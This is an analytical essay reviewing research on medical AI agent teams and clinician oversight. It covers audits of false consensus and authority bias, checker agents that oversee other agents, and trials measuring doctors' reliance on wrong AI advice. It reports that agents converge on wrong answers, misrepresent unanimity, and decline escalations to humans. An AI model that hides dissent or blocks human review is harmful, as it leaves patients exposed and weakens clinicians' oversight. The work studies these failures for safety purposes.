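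One objection is that an agent must classify the case before anyone knows whether it falls inside the boundary. Ruth's summary describes a patient who fits a coronary protocol, so a rule such as "act alone on typical coronary cases" would cover her. Fixed software limits can cap a dose but cannot detect that the record describes the wrong disease. Delegation also tends to grow, because each month without a visible accident makes the next extension look reasonable, even though few accidents become visible when nobody reviews the delegated cases.

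The other objection, from Bainbridge, is that if agents handle the routine cases, clinicians see mostly difficult ones and have less practice to prepare them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically returning control to the operator as an empirically well understood way to prevent complacency. For medicine, Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of practice without AI, simulated cases in which the AI fails, and "surprise breaks" from using AI.

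These measures seem sensible as long as clinicians and agents perform about equally well. If the agents become clearly better at the routine work, a doctor who practises unaided gives some patients worse care today so that other patients will later have a doctor who can step in. Simulators avoid that trade-off for failures that people have anticipated. Bainbridge pointed out that they can't reproduce unknown failures, so they can teach at most a general strategy for handling those. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

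## Audits of multi-agent systems on test cases

In the hypothetical case of Ruth, care went wrong at a handoff that nobody saw. To find out how often interactions between agents go wrong in real systems, researchers have given teams of agents medical exam questions with known answers and examined the resulting conversations.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit. It uses a method called MedAgentAudit to examine six published designs for medical agent teams. In MAC, several general medical agents discuss a case until a supervisor agent decides that they agree. MedAgents recruits specialist agents to suit the question. Another agent merges their opinions into a report, which the specialists review, over several rounds if necessary. ReConcile has no merging agent and takes a vote weighted by each agent's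 confidence. ColaCare has a fixed panel of doctor agents that must endorse a joint conclusion. HealthcareAgent adds safety reviewers, and MDAgents sends easy questions to a single agent and hard ones to a team.

To build a list of failures, Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 logs from these designs. They gave 720 of the logs, with the correct answers, to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, which labelled the errors it found in the collaboration. Two clinical experts then merged these labels into ten types of failure. To test the list, two experts independently read 360 other logs. They found no failures outside the ten types and agreed fairly well on which types were present (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement).

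The main test was too large for doctors to read, so another agent, an auditor running on Google's Gemini-3-Flash, read it. At fixed steps in each conversation, the auditor received the case and what the agents had written so far, and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each failure possible at that step had occurred. It did not influence the conversation.

Zhu and colleagues checked the auditor on 200 steps where it had reported a failure and 200 where it had not. Three clinical experts judged each step without knowing the auditor's answer. Judged against the experts' majority view, the auditor caught 96.5% of failures (sensitivity 0.965) and cleared 80.8% of the steps without one (specificity 0.808). It missed six failures and raised 48 false alarms, so the experts rejected about a quarter of its 200 reports. The published scores imply that the experts upheld only 13 of its 20 reports of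 observations that the case didn't support. The audit's rates are therefore approximate and could be too high or too low. If a type of failure is rare, missed failures in 3% of the steps the auditor cleared can outnumber all its false alarms.

The main test put 600 questions through six multi-agent designs, each run with four different models, for a total of 14,400 cases. Half were text questions from licensing exams, specialist exams and research abstracts. The other half asked about an image, such as a CT scan or a pathology slide. Within a run, every agent used the same model.

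### What went wrong between the agents

| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent reports a finding that the text or image doesn't support | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | An agent answers without properly using the image or other required input | 4.59% |
| Discussion | The recruited specialties don't fit the question | 22.71% |
| Discussion | An agent in a specialist role shows no specialist knowledge | 42.73% |
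| Discussion | Agents repeat their initial views without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| Discussion | Contradictory claims remain unresolved | 9.33% |
| Synthesis | A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| Synthesis | An opinion prevails because of the speaker's role (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| Synthesis | Agents reach one answer for incompatible reasons, and nobody notices | 5.48% |
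| Synthesis | The conclusion changes between rounds without new information | 18.53% |

Each rate counts only cases in which the auditor looked for that failure. The last one, for example, covers just 545 cases.

The 98.42% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because repeating a correct answer does no harm and many teams were right from the start. On the licensing exam questions, most teams got at least 90% right although their agents repeated themselves in about nine reviews out of ten. The repetition is a problem because agreement in a later round added almost no evidence. A doctor who hears that four agents agreed after two rounds of discussion learns little more than they would from the agents' first answers, which all came from one model.

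Teams in this audit were about as accurate as single models, as we would expect if discussion rarely brings new evidence. Zhu and colleagues also gave the questions to each model working alone, which allows 144 comparisons between a team and its underlying model. The team scored higher in 57, lower in 70 and the same in 17. Across all the questions, the single models got 73.7% right and the teams 73.3%. Some teams did better than their model alone. Gemini-3-Flash got 69% of one set of radiology questions right alone and between 72% and 79% in teams. But on the research abstracts, GPT-5.2 fell from 77% alone to between 67% and 72% in teams. Each comparison rests on about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little. These results give a hospital little reason to buy a team in the hope that its agents will catch each other's mistakes.

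Authority bias was more common in later rounds. The auditor found it in 35.30% of the 4,802 steps where an agent merged opinions for the first time, 63.23% of the 310 in the second round and 68.75% of the 96 in the third. This may be because agents become more deferential the longer they talk. But teams generally stopped once they agreed, so the later figures come from the small share of questions that stayed contested, and those may have been prone to authority bias from the start. Separating these explanations would require following the same contested questions from round to round.

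Authority bias depended at least as much on the type of question as on the round. With GPT-5.2, it appeared in 2.3% of first merges on text questions and 37.2% on image questions. Zhu and colleagues point out that the first written description of an image can influence every later step, even if no agent inspects the image again. An agent merging several descriptions may then have little basis for weighing them except which one came from the "radiologist".

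A wrong majority overrode a correct minority in just 5.11% of cases, partly because this can happen only when a minority is correct. The rate was between 17% and 19% at the synthesis and decision steps of the second and third rounds.

In one audited case, a MAC team running on Qwen-3VL, a small open model, had to decide whether a photograph showed the petrous portion of the temporal bone, a dense part of the skull that houses the inner ear. The photograph showed a post-mortem specimen and a white rectangular label. In the first round, one agent picked the correct answer but described the label as a "surgical clamp" and the scene as a "surgical exposure". An evaluation that scored only this first answer would have marked it correct. During the discussion, no agent corrected the mistake about the label, the team treated the specimen as a live operation, and every agent eventually agreed on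 the wrong answer.

### What the final summary hides

A doctor who received only the result of that discussion would have seen unanimous agreement. A vote count would have made things worse, and no dissent remained to display. A record of changes between rounds would have helped, because it would have shown that an agent dropped its first answer without new information. The source evidence would have helped most, because a pathologist who saw the words "surgical clamp" next to the photograph could probably have spotted the mistake in seconds.

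In other audited cases, a doctor would need different information. On one brain scan, an agent in a radiology role identified enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain), but two others read them as normal, and the merged answer matched the majority. A doctor would need to see the dissent and the finding behind it. In another case, three specialist agents chose the same answer but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The merging agent described this as a difference in terminology, so a doctor would need to see each agent's reasons as well as its answer.

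Role names can mislead too. A MedAgents team recruited radiology, internal medicine and surgery agents, but no pathologist, to read a slide of cervical tissue. In most such systems, each specialist is the same general model with a different instruction, so a doctor learns very little from "reviewed by surgery" on a summary unless the reasoning draws on surgical knowledge.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a unanimous output should include links from its claims to the evidence, the distribution of votes, the dissenting reasons, any changes between rounds and any unresolved contradictions. In Ruth's case, most of this list would have been empty, because agents that share one summary have little to disagree about. Only the source evidence, here the interview transcript shown beside the summary, would have revealed that the summary omitted the tearing pain. If a checkpoint has room for only one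 of these items, the source evidence seems the best choice, because it can expose an error that every agent shares. Dissenting reasons are quicker to read and could help the doctor choose which cases to check against the source.

A doctor with 45 seconds per proposal could not read the whole list. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat unanimous AI recommendations as preliminary hypotheses. This advice is sound, but it comes close to telling them to check everything. Their audit also did not test whether clinicians catch more errors when they see dissent, evidence and changes between rounds than when they see only the summary.

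### Hints at "fault points"

A system could tell clinicians when to step in instead of showing them everything. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (September 2026), Liu, Mehta and colleagues looked for moments when an agent's reasoning is easiest to influence, which they call fault points.

They turned 214 exam questions into simulated consultations. A doctor agent talked to a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more, while a further agent supplied test results. All of them ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. After every turn the doctor agent had to name its best current diagnosis. The researchers converted each diagnosis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the one before:

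*s*ₜ = (*v*ₜ · *v*ₜ₋₁) / (|*v*ₜ| |*v*ₜ₋₁|)

Here *v*ₜ is the vector for the diagnosis at turn *t*. The similarity *s*ₜ is 1 if the diagnosis has not changed and falls as the new diagnosis moves further from the old one. A turn counted as a fault point if its similarity was below 0.5462, the cutoff for the lowest tenth of all turns. If a consultation had several fault points, the researchers normally used the one with the lowest similarity. Many fault points came at turn 2 or 3, or at turn 11, when the specialist joined.

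This measure detects changes in an agent's position, which aren't necessarily mistakes. It records a fault point when a doctor agent replaces a wrong diagnosis with the right one, but none when an agent settles on acute coronary syndrome at once and keeps to it, as in Ruth's case. A live system also could not apply the full rule, because the turn with the lowest similarity can be identified only after the consultation has ended.

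In these tests, a language model with access to the correct diagnosis played the human's role, and no clinician took part. At a fault point, the model suggested a specialty and a subcategory, either correct or deliberately wrong, with or without a few sentences of reasoning. For a patient with an epidermoid cyst, for example, the correct suggestion was dermatology and "cutaneous cysts".

Without hints, the doctor agent got 58% of the 214 cases right. The hint experiments used smaller subsets, mostly of 25 to 50 cases. In the basic comparison, accuracy was 50% with no hint, 56% with a correct hint and 60% with a correct hint plus reasons. Wrong hints, with or without reasons, lowered it to 48%. Correct hints also made the doctor agent more likely to settle on a diagnosis early, sometimes without consulting the specialist. Wrong hints led to more tests and more disagreement.

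A separate test compared hints by phase in 25 cases that had a fault point in both the patient and specialist conversations, so each case accounts for four percentage points.

| Hint | Patient phase only | Specialist phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Correct, with reasons | 64% | 52% | 60% |
| Wrong | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong, with reasons | 32% | 48% | 36% |

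The best result, 76%, is a gain of four cases. Wrong hints lowered the result by three to seven cases. Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that wrong or biased interventions reduced performance by up to 6%, but the largest drop in this table is 28 points.

The abstract's claim of an improvement of up to 40% needs even more care. Gains of about that size appear only against a baseline of 19.0%, or four cases out of 21, while the best gains in the other comparisons were 10 to 16 points. The 21 cases were selected using a different definition of a fault point, based on how far the current diagnosis was from the correct one, so the agent's diagnosis in them was already badly wrong. With correct, reasoned hints, the agent got 12 right instead of four. But wrong hints also raised the number, to six or seven, so part of the improvement probably came from making the agent reconsider. The same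 19.0% is also the baseline for a test with up to three hints per case, which supposedly used 25 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 25 gives 19.0%.

A real clinician wouldn't know the diagnosis, and some of their hints would be wrong. The phase results allow a rough estimate of how often the hints would have to be right to improve accuracy. With unexplained hints in both phases, a clinician who is right with probability *p* would bring accuracy to 76*p* + 40(1 − *p*) percent, which beats the 60% baseline only if *p* is above about 56%. With reasoned hints in the patient phase alone, *p* would have to exceed about 88%. In the other single-phase conditions, even a clinician who was always right wouldn't have improved accuracy. These thresholds are uncertain because there were so few cases, but they suggest that hints from a partly informed supervisor can make a team of agents less accurate.

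The agents did resist some bad advice. One doctor agent, whose patient had a rectal mass and daily bleeding, kept asking about the mass despite three suggestions of diabetes. A plausible error had more effect. The doctor agent for a confused, feverish patient seriously considered a hint of viral encephalitis before returning to the correct diagnosis, a reaction to an antipsychotic drug. A real clinician's wrong hints would usually be plausible.

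It is also unclear whether fault points are good moments to intervene, because the main tests did not give the same hints at ordinary turns in the same cases. A larger test with 1,061 scenarios gave hints at a fixed moment, after the patient interview. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 30.2% when the hint included the correct specialty and reasons, and to 29.7% when it included a wrong specialty and reasons.

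### Agents that check other agents

Agents could also do some of the supervising. They can look at every case, which no clinician has time to do, and they cost little. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system modelled on a clinical hierarchy in which a nurse can call a physician and a physician can call a specialist.

A recruiting agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, and a router assigns each recruited agent to one of three tiers according to complexity and risk. The first tier screens for obvious dangers, the second reviews the case within a specialty, and the third handles the most complex or critical cases. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasons, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, or the tier jointly decides to escalate, the case goes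 to the next tier, whose agents can accept it or send it back with feedback. A final agent combines all the opinions, and the system can also request human input.

In one example, a doctor who had prescribed the wrong drug to a dialysis patient with a pacemaker asked for help writing a short apology. A pharmacist agent in the first tier rated the case high-risk and escalated it, and the second tier escalated it again. The final output called for an immediate investigation of the error, which was much more urgent for the patient than the apology.

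Kim and colleagues compared this system with single models and other agent teams on five safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored best on all five, although on the four percentage scales it led the runner-up by only 0.7 to 4.9 points. Removing the first-tier agents hurt performance more than removing any other tier, and putting the strongest model in the first tier worked nearly as well as using it everywhere. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found about early misreadings, since an error that gets past the first reader is hard to recover from. But the benchmarks mostly test whether a system refuses unethical requests, resists manipulation and makes acceptable choices in written scenarios. They don't test whether one agent can find a mistake in another agent's diagnosis, which is what Ruth needed.

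Six doctors took part in an additional study with 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decision first, then saw the system's decision and a flowchart of how it had escalated the case. The system alone was correct in eight scenarios. The doctors' feedback corrected four of its 12 errors and changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones, bringing the total correct to 12. Because the system had only eight correct answers, the true rate at which feedback makes correct answers wrong could be as high as about 30%.

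The doctors on their own averaged 51.8%, so the doctors and the system together did better than either alone. The doctors' ratings agreed moderately on whether a case needed human oversight (a reliability of 0.61, where 1 is perfect), weakly on whether the system's output was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on how confident they were that the system had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). If experienced doctors can't agree on whether an escalated case was handled safely, one doctor's review isn't enough to establish whether it was.

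The system requested a human more often when the last agent was confident, because its requests depended largely on how much was at stake. This is safer than relying on an agent to report uncertainty, since an agent can be confident and wrong. The system would probably have called a doctor to Ruth's bedside, because chest pain with raised troponin is high-risk under any interpretation. But the doctor would have arrived with the same summary and leading diagnosis, and would still have had to think to ask how the pain began.

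The hierarchy can also keep a case from moving up. Second-tier agents rejected 15% of the escalations from the first tier, and third-tier agents rejected about 30% of those from the second. Some of these rejections must save effort, but Kim and colleagues do not report how many were mistakes. A hospital could reduce this risk with a rule that no agent may cancel another agent's request for a human.

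On this evidence, agents that check other agents can direct a clinician's attention but can't replace it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their overseeing agents may make correlated errors, especially if they share an underlying model, in which case another tier adds little independent checking. Zhu and colleagues' auditor was better at finding faults in a conversation, perhaps because it had a specific list of failures to look for and the original case to compare against. A hospital could run such an auditor live and send flagged cases to a clinician, but it would have to choose the flags carefully, because a flag for repeated views would be raised in nearly every case. Flags for unresolved contradictions or overruled minority views would be rarer and more useful, if clinicians could tolerate false alarms at roughly the rate in the validation test.

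### Older models, exam questions and care today

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the best available, and some of the failures depend strongly on the model. On text questions, Qwen-3, a small open model, made unsupported observations in 6.5% of its first readings, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.2. On images, the rates were 40.2% for Qwen-3VL and 8.3% for GPT-5.2. Current models probably misread cases even less often, so a hospital shouldn't use the 16.63% figure to predict how its own system will behave.

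Repetition depended much less on the model. GPT-5.2's agents repeated earlier views in about 80% of first-round reviews, compared with 89% for Qwen-3 on text. This makes sense if repetition is partly due to the design, in which agents read each other's conclusions and are asked whether they agree. A better model in the same design may simply repeat correct views more often. That would benefit patients, but the agents would appear to agree just as much when they were wrong.

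In *AI Consilium* (October 2026), Bokov, Panin and colleagues tested eight models on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model wrote separate opinions in several specialist roles, then combined them through rounds of review. A language model calibrated against doctors' ratings scored the reports on 190 cases. With a structured format, the combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, including factual grounding. GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer OpenAI model, ranked first on every component and needed the fewest rounds to reach consensus.

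This result is more encouraging than the audit by Zhu and colleagues, but the two are compatible, because a second look at priorities and missing facts can improve a written report even if the diagnosis stays the same. Bokov and colleagues warn, however, that consensus is no substitute for quality, and that teams often do better simply because they use more computation than a single answer. They did not compare their teams with one model given the same computation. Some of these published cases may also have been in the models' training data.

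Exam questions are useful because the answer is known and researchers can rerun the same case with one thing changed. These tests can show that a type of failure exists and which designs are prone to it, but not how often it would harm patients. Whoever wrote a multiple-choice question has already selected the relevant findings. Even the simulated patients in the fault-point study answered from a finished case description, and no messages between the agents were lost or cut short. To measure the kind of loss that harmed Ruth, an audit would have to start from recorded patient interviews and compare every later summary with what the patients said.

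## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

When a team of AI agents settles on a wrong answer, the doctor who reads it may be the last person able to catch the mistake. Several research groups have measured how often doctors catch AI mistakes by showing them advice that is sometimes wrong and scoring their decisions. In nearly all of these experiments, the advice comes from a single model.

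### AI training as a safeguard

A doctor who knows how language models fail might check them more carefully. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using the usual reference sources. For each case, they could choose to open a recommendation from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to six unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

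Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). The rules in the trial's registration on MedPath give half credit for a partly correct leading diagnosis, so these two scores are not simply shares of correct diagnoses.

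The 14-point average understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. Both groups saw the same advice on three of the cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the three cases with wrong advice, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been nearer 40 points. This estimate is rough, but it is probably more relevant to a doctor at a checkpoint, who sees the agents' proposal every time.

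Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It does show that after 20 hours of training, including some on critical evaluation, doctors' scores depended heavily on whether the AI was right. A hospital that relies on training as its safeguard needs better evidence than course completion records.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, although Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the comparison group as unassisted. Part of the gap is therefore help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the errors. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, allows a crude estimate of the size of that part. It compared 60 AI-trained physicians with and without access to a language model, and Qazi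 reports an improvement of 27.5 points. Qazi credits the training, but both groups had it. If good advice adds that much to a case, losing it on three of six cases would lower the average by about 14 points, which is the gap found in the later trial.

By this estimate, doctors who received a wrong recommendation performed, on average, about as well as they would have without AI. I would not rely heavily on this estimate, because the two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases, and the average could combine some doctors whom the errors badly misled with others who noticed them.

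### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to make doctors more careful at the right moments. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional recommendations from GPT-5.1, a later ChatGPT model, and again planted errors in three. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues, or nudges. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

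Under the plan registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determines the colour. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange means it is higher but below 100%. Green requires full confidence from all three models. The standard safety warning stays on the screen even when the colour is green.

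Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the nudges scored 7.6 points higher than the group without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure averages three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice, so it doesn't show whether the nudges lowered scores when the advice was right. It could reflect a gain of about 15 points on the cases with wrong advice and no change on the others, or a gain of 20 and a loss of 5.

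This matters because AI systems in use should be wrong much less than half the time. Suppose the nudges cost *c* points on a case with right advice. To produce the observed average, they must then gain 15.2 + *c* points on a case with wrong advice. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the average effect is

*e*(15.2 + *c*) − (1 − *e*)*c*

With half the advice wrong, this equals 7.6 whatever *c* is. With 5% wrong, it equals 0.76 − 0.9*c*, so the nudges would reduce the average score if they lowered scores on cases with right advice by more than about 0.8 points. A few doctors who second-guess a good recommendation under an orange light could cause a drop of that size, and a trial of 72 people would be unlikely to detect it.

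The traffic light is also more than a "nudge", because it gives the doctor three more opinions. Doctors may have improved because the lights were accurate, without thinking harder about the case. The errors were fairly easy to catch, since the researchers had planted them by hand and the rating models hadn't made them themselves. Other models are more likely to share an error that a model makes naturally. Three models that rated Ruth's heparin order from the same faulty summary might all be confident.

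### Citations and appropriate reliance

Showing doctors the evidence behind an answer is another way to help them check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their agent, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches again if it rates the results as insufficient, and shows the passages it used alongside its answer.

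Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all past residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, rated whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model, and the researchers relied on the mistakes it made rather than planting errors.

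With CORA, physicians' accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

An average like this mixes two kinds of behaviour, so Chanda and colleagues used two measures of appropriate reliance:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the physician switched to CORA's answer, out of those where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right.
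- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the physician kept their own answer, out of those where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong.

The physicians accepted 64.3% (110 of 171) of the corrections they needed from CORA and kept 64.6% (31 of 48) of the right answers that it disputed. A doctor who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians were therefore using some judgement, but they made the wrong choice in more than a third of each kind of case. Rejecting correct advice can also harm patients, as when clinicians in a Kenyan trial ignored valid alerts.

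The results changed a great deal with the physician's opinion of the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians' resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 34.8% when they thought a citation supported the advice. They did not reliably notice when a cited passage covered the right disease and drug but did not establish the answer.

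Both cells in the bottom row are small, with confidence intervals of 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, so a real difference is likely but its size is uncertain. Citation support was also not randomly assigned. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated them generously. Some questions may also have been confusing enough to produce both a favourable rating and a wrong switch. To settle this, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, only matches the topic, or contradicts them.

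Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought the citations supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. The 92% resistance to wrong answers partly reflects physicians' tendency to keep their own answers, since those who saw no support also rejected two thirds of CORA's correct answers. A display that made doctors distrust the citations might therefore preserve some right answers but prevent a larger number of corrections.

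### Physicians as reviewers of CORA

The published counts also let us test the condition from the earlier discussion of error and review, that a reviewer helps only if they catch more errors than they spoil correct answers. The counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%) and the physicians' final answer in 608. If we treat the physicians as CORA's reviewers, they caught 31 of its 92 errors (34%) but ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%), so their review made the final answers less accurate than CORA's own.

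In all 31 catches, the physician had the right answer from the start and kept it after seeing CORA's wrong one. In the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, no physician ended up with the right answer. If this holds more widely, a doctor who hasn't formed a view of the case can't be expected to find the error by reading the proposal, even with the sources attached.

These results do not justify removing the doctor. The questions came from public exam collections that the model may have seen in training, and the researchers used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence. Each question also contained all the necessary information, and there was no patient who could add to it. But before a hospital counts a doctor's approval as a safety gain, it should measure both the wrong answers that doctors catch (*d*) and the correct answers that they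 spoil (*f*).

### Explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations did not help clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy that biased AI models caused. This was an early warning for developers, who have long hoped that a doctor who sees why a model gave an answer will notice when the reason is bad. Clinicians in the study saw predictions from image-reading models, some of them deliberately biased, with or without pictures marking the parts of the image behind each prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how some of these pictures pointed openly to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

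The form of a language model's explanation seems to affect how accurately doctors diagnose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases with no AI, a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Physicians given the reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points above those without AI, 7.2 above those given the standard answer, and 9.7 above those given the list. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, the list also increased the risk that physicians followed a wrong suggestion, even though doctors use such lists all the time.

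Ruth's doctor saw a list of this kind, with acute coronary syndrome at the top. Written steps might have helped the doctor more, because a reader can check each one against the case and notice which doesn't fit. But the groups had only 23 to 30 physicians each, so the advantage could be much smaller than it appears. Bokov and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer it reached on other grounds. And written steps based on Ruth's faulty summary would not have conflicted with it.

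### Being pulled partway

A doctor can make a mistake without accepting the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a real algorithm that was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

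On average, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, experts switched to the algorithm's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right judgement into a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases give an automation bias rate of about 7% of all estimates made with AI.

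The experts weighted the algorithm's estimate almost equally with their own first estimate. An expert who would have said 32% alone would tend to settle around 22% after seeing the algorithm's 12%. This expert has rejected the AI's answer but still ended up on the wrong side of the threshold. Doses, risk scores and urgency ratings could mislead a clinician in the same way, and a log that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would show an override despite the AI's influence.

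Some of the 38 might have changed anyway. No group repeated the task without AI, and people's visual estimates vary from one occasion to the next.

Experts made 19 of these harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown, by 28 points on average compared with 19. Experts also moved more towards the algorithm when they were short of time, and those with more years of experience relied on the algorithm less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, which a countdown imitates only loosely.

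### Who gives the first opinion

If doctors reliably defend only answers they already hold, it seems sensible to have them commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians wrote their own answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI also compared the two opinions.

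Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they saw the AI second and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10. The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to action.

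This is weak evidence against making doctors go first. The AI alone scored 87%, so moving towards its answers usually helped, and the researchers planted no errors. The order that works best when the advice is good may not be the safer one when it is wrong. Even with this fairly accurate system, physicians who went first scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 of 146 cases after seeing the AI's opinion, and higher in 52.

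The physician's opinion influenced the AI too, even though the AI had been instructed to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A doctor who types "probably coronary" into Ruth's record before the agents run may get the same idea back from several of them and take it as confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by recording the doctor's first opinion where the agents can't read it until they have given theirs.

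### Why the rates differ

The results of these experiments range from a few percent to more than half, mostly because the experiments measure different things. The highest results come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

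| Study | Where the wrong advice came from | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi's 2025 trial | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | Average score over all six cases | 14.0 points lower |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted in 12 of 40 cases | Correct ratings by very experienced readers | 82.3% fell to 45.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | The system's own errors | Right answers given up, when the physician was right and CORA wrong | 17 of 48 (35%) |
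| Rosbach and colleagues | The algorithm's own errors | Right judgements turned wrong, among all estimates with AI | 38 of 560 (7%) |
| Everett and colleagues | The system's own errors, if any | Cases with a lower score on diagnosis and next steps | 12 of 146 (8%) |

The choice of denominator alone can change a rate more than tenfold. Physicians gave up 17 right answers when they deferred to CORA, which would be a rate of 2.3% (17 out of 736) if counted the way Rosbach and colleagues count. The pathologists' 7% would be higher if it covered only the images where the expert was right and the algorithm was wrong.

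For a hospital, the expected harm from wrong AI advice depends on how often the AI is wrong when the doctor would have been right, multiplied by how often the doctor then follows the AI's advice. In the CORA study, these rates were 6.5% and 35%. Better models reduce the first rate, and today's are much better than GPT-4o or Llama-4 Scout. But they may increase the second, because doctors may become complacent and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

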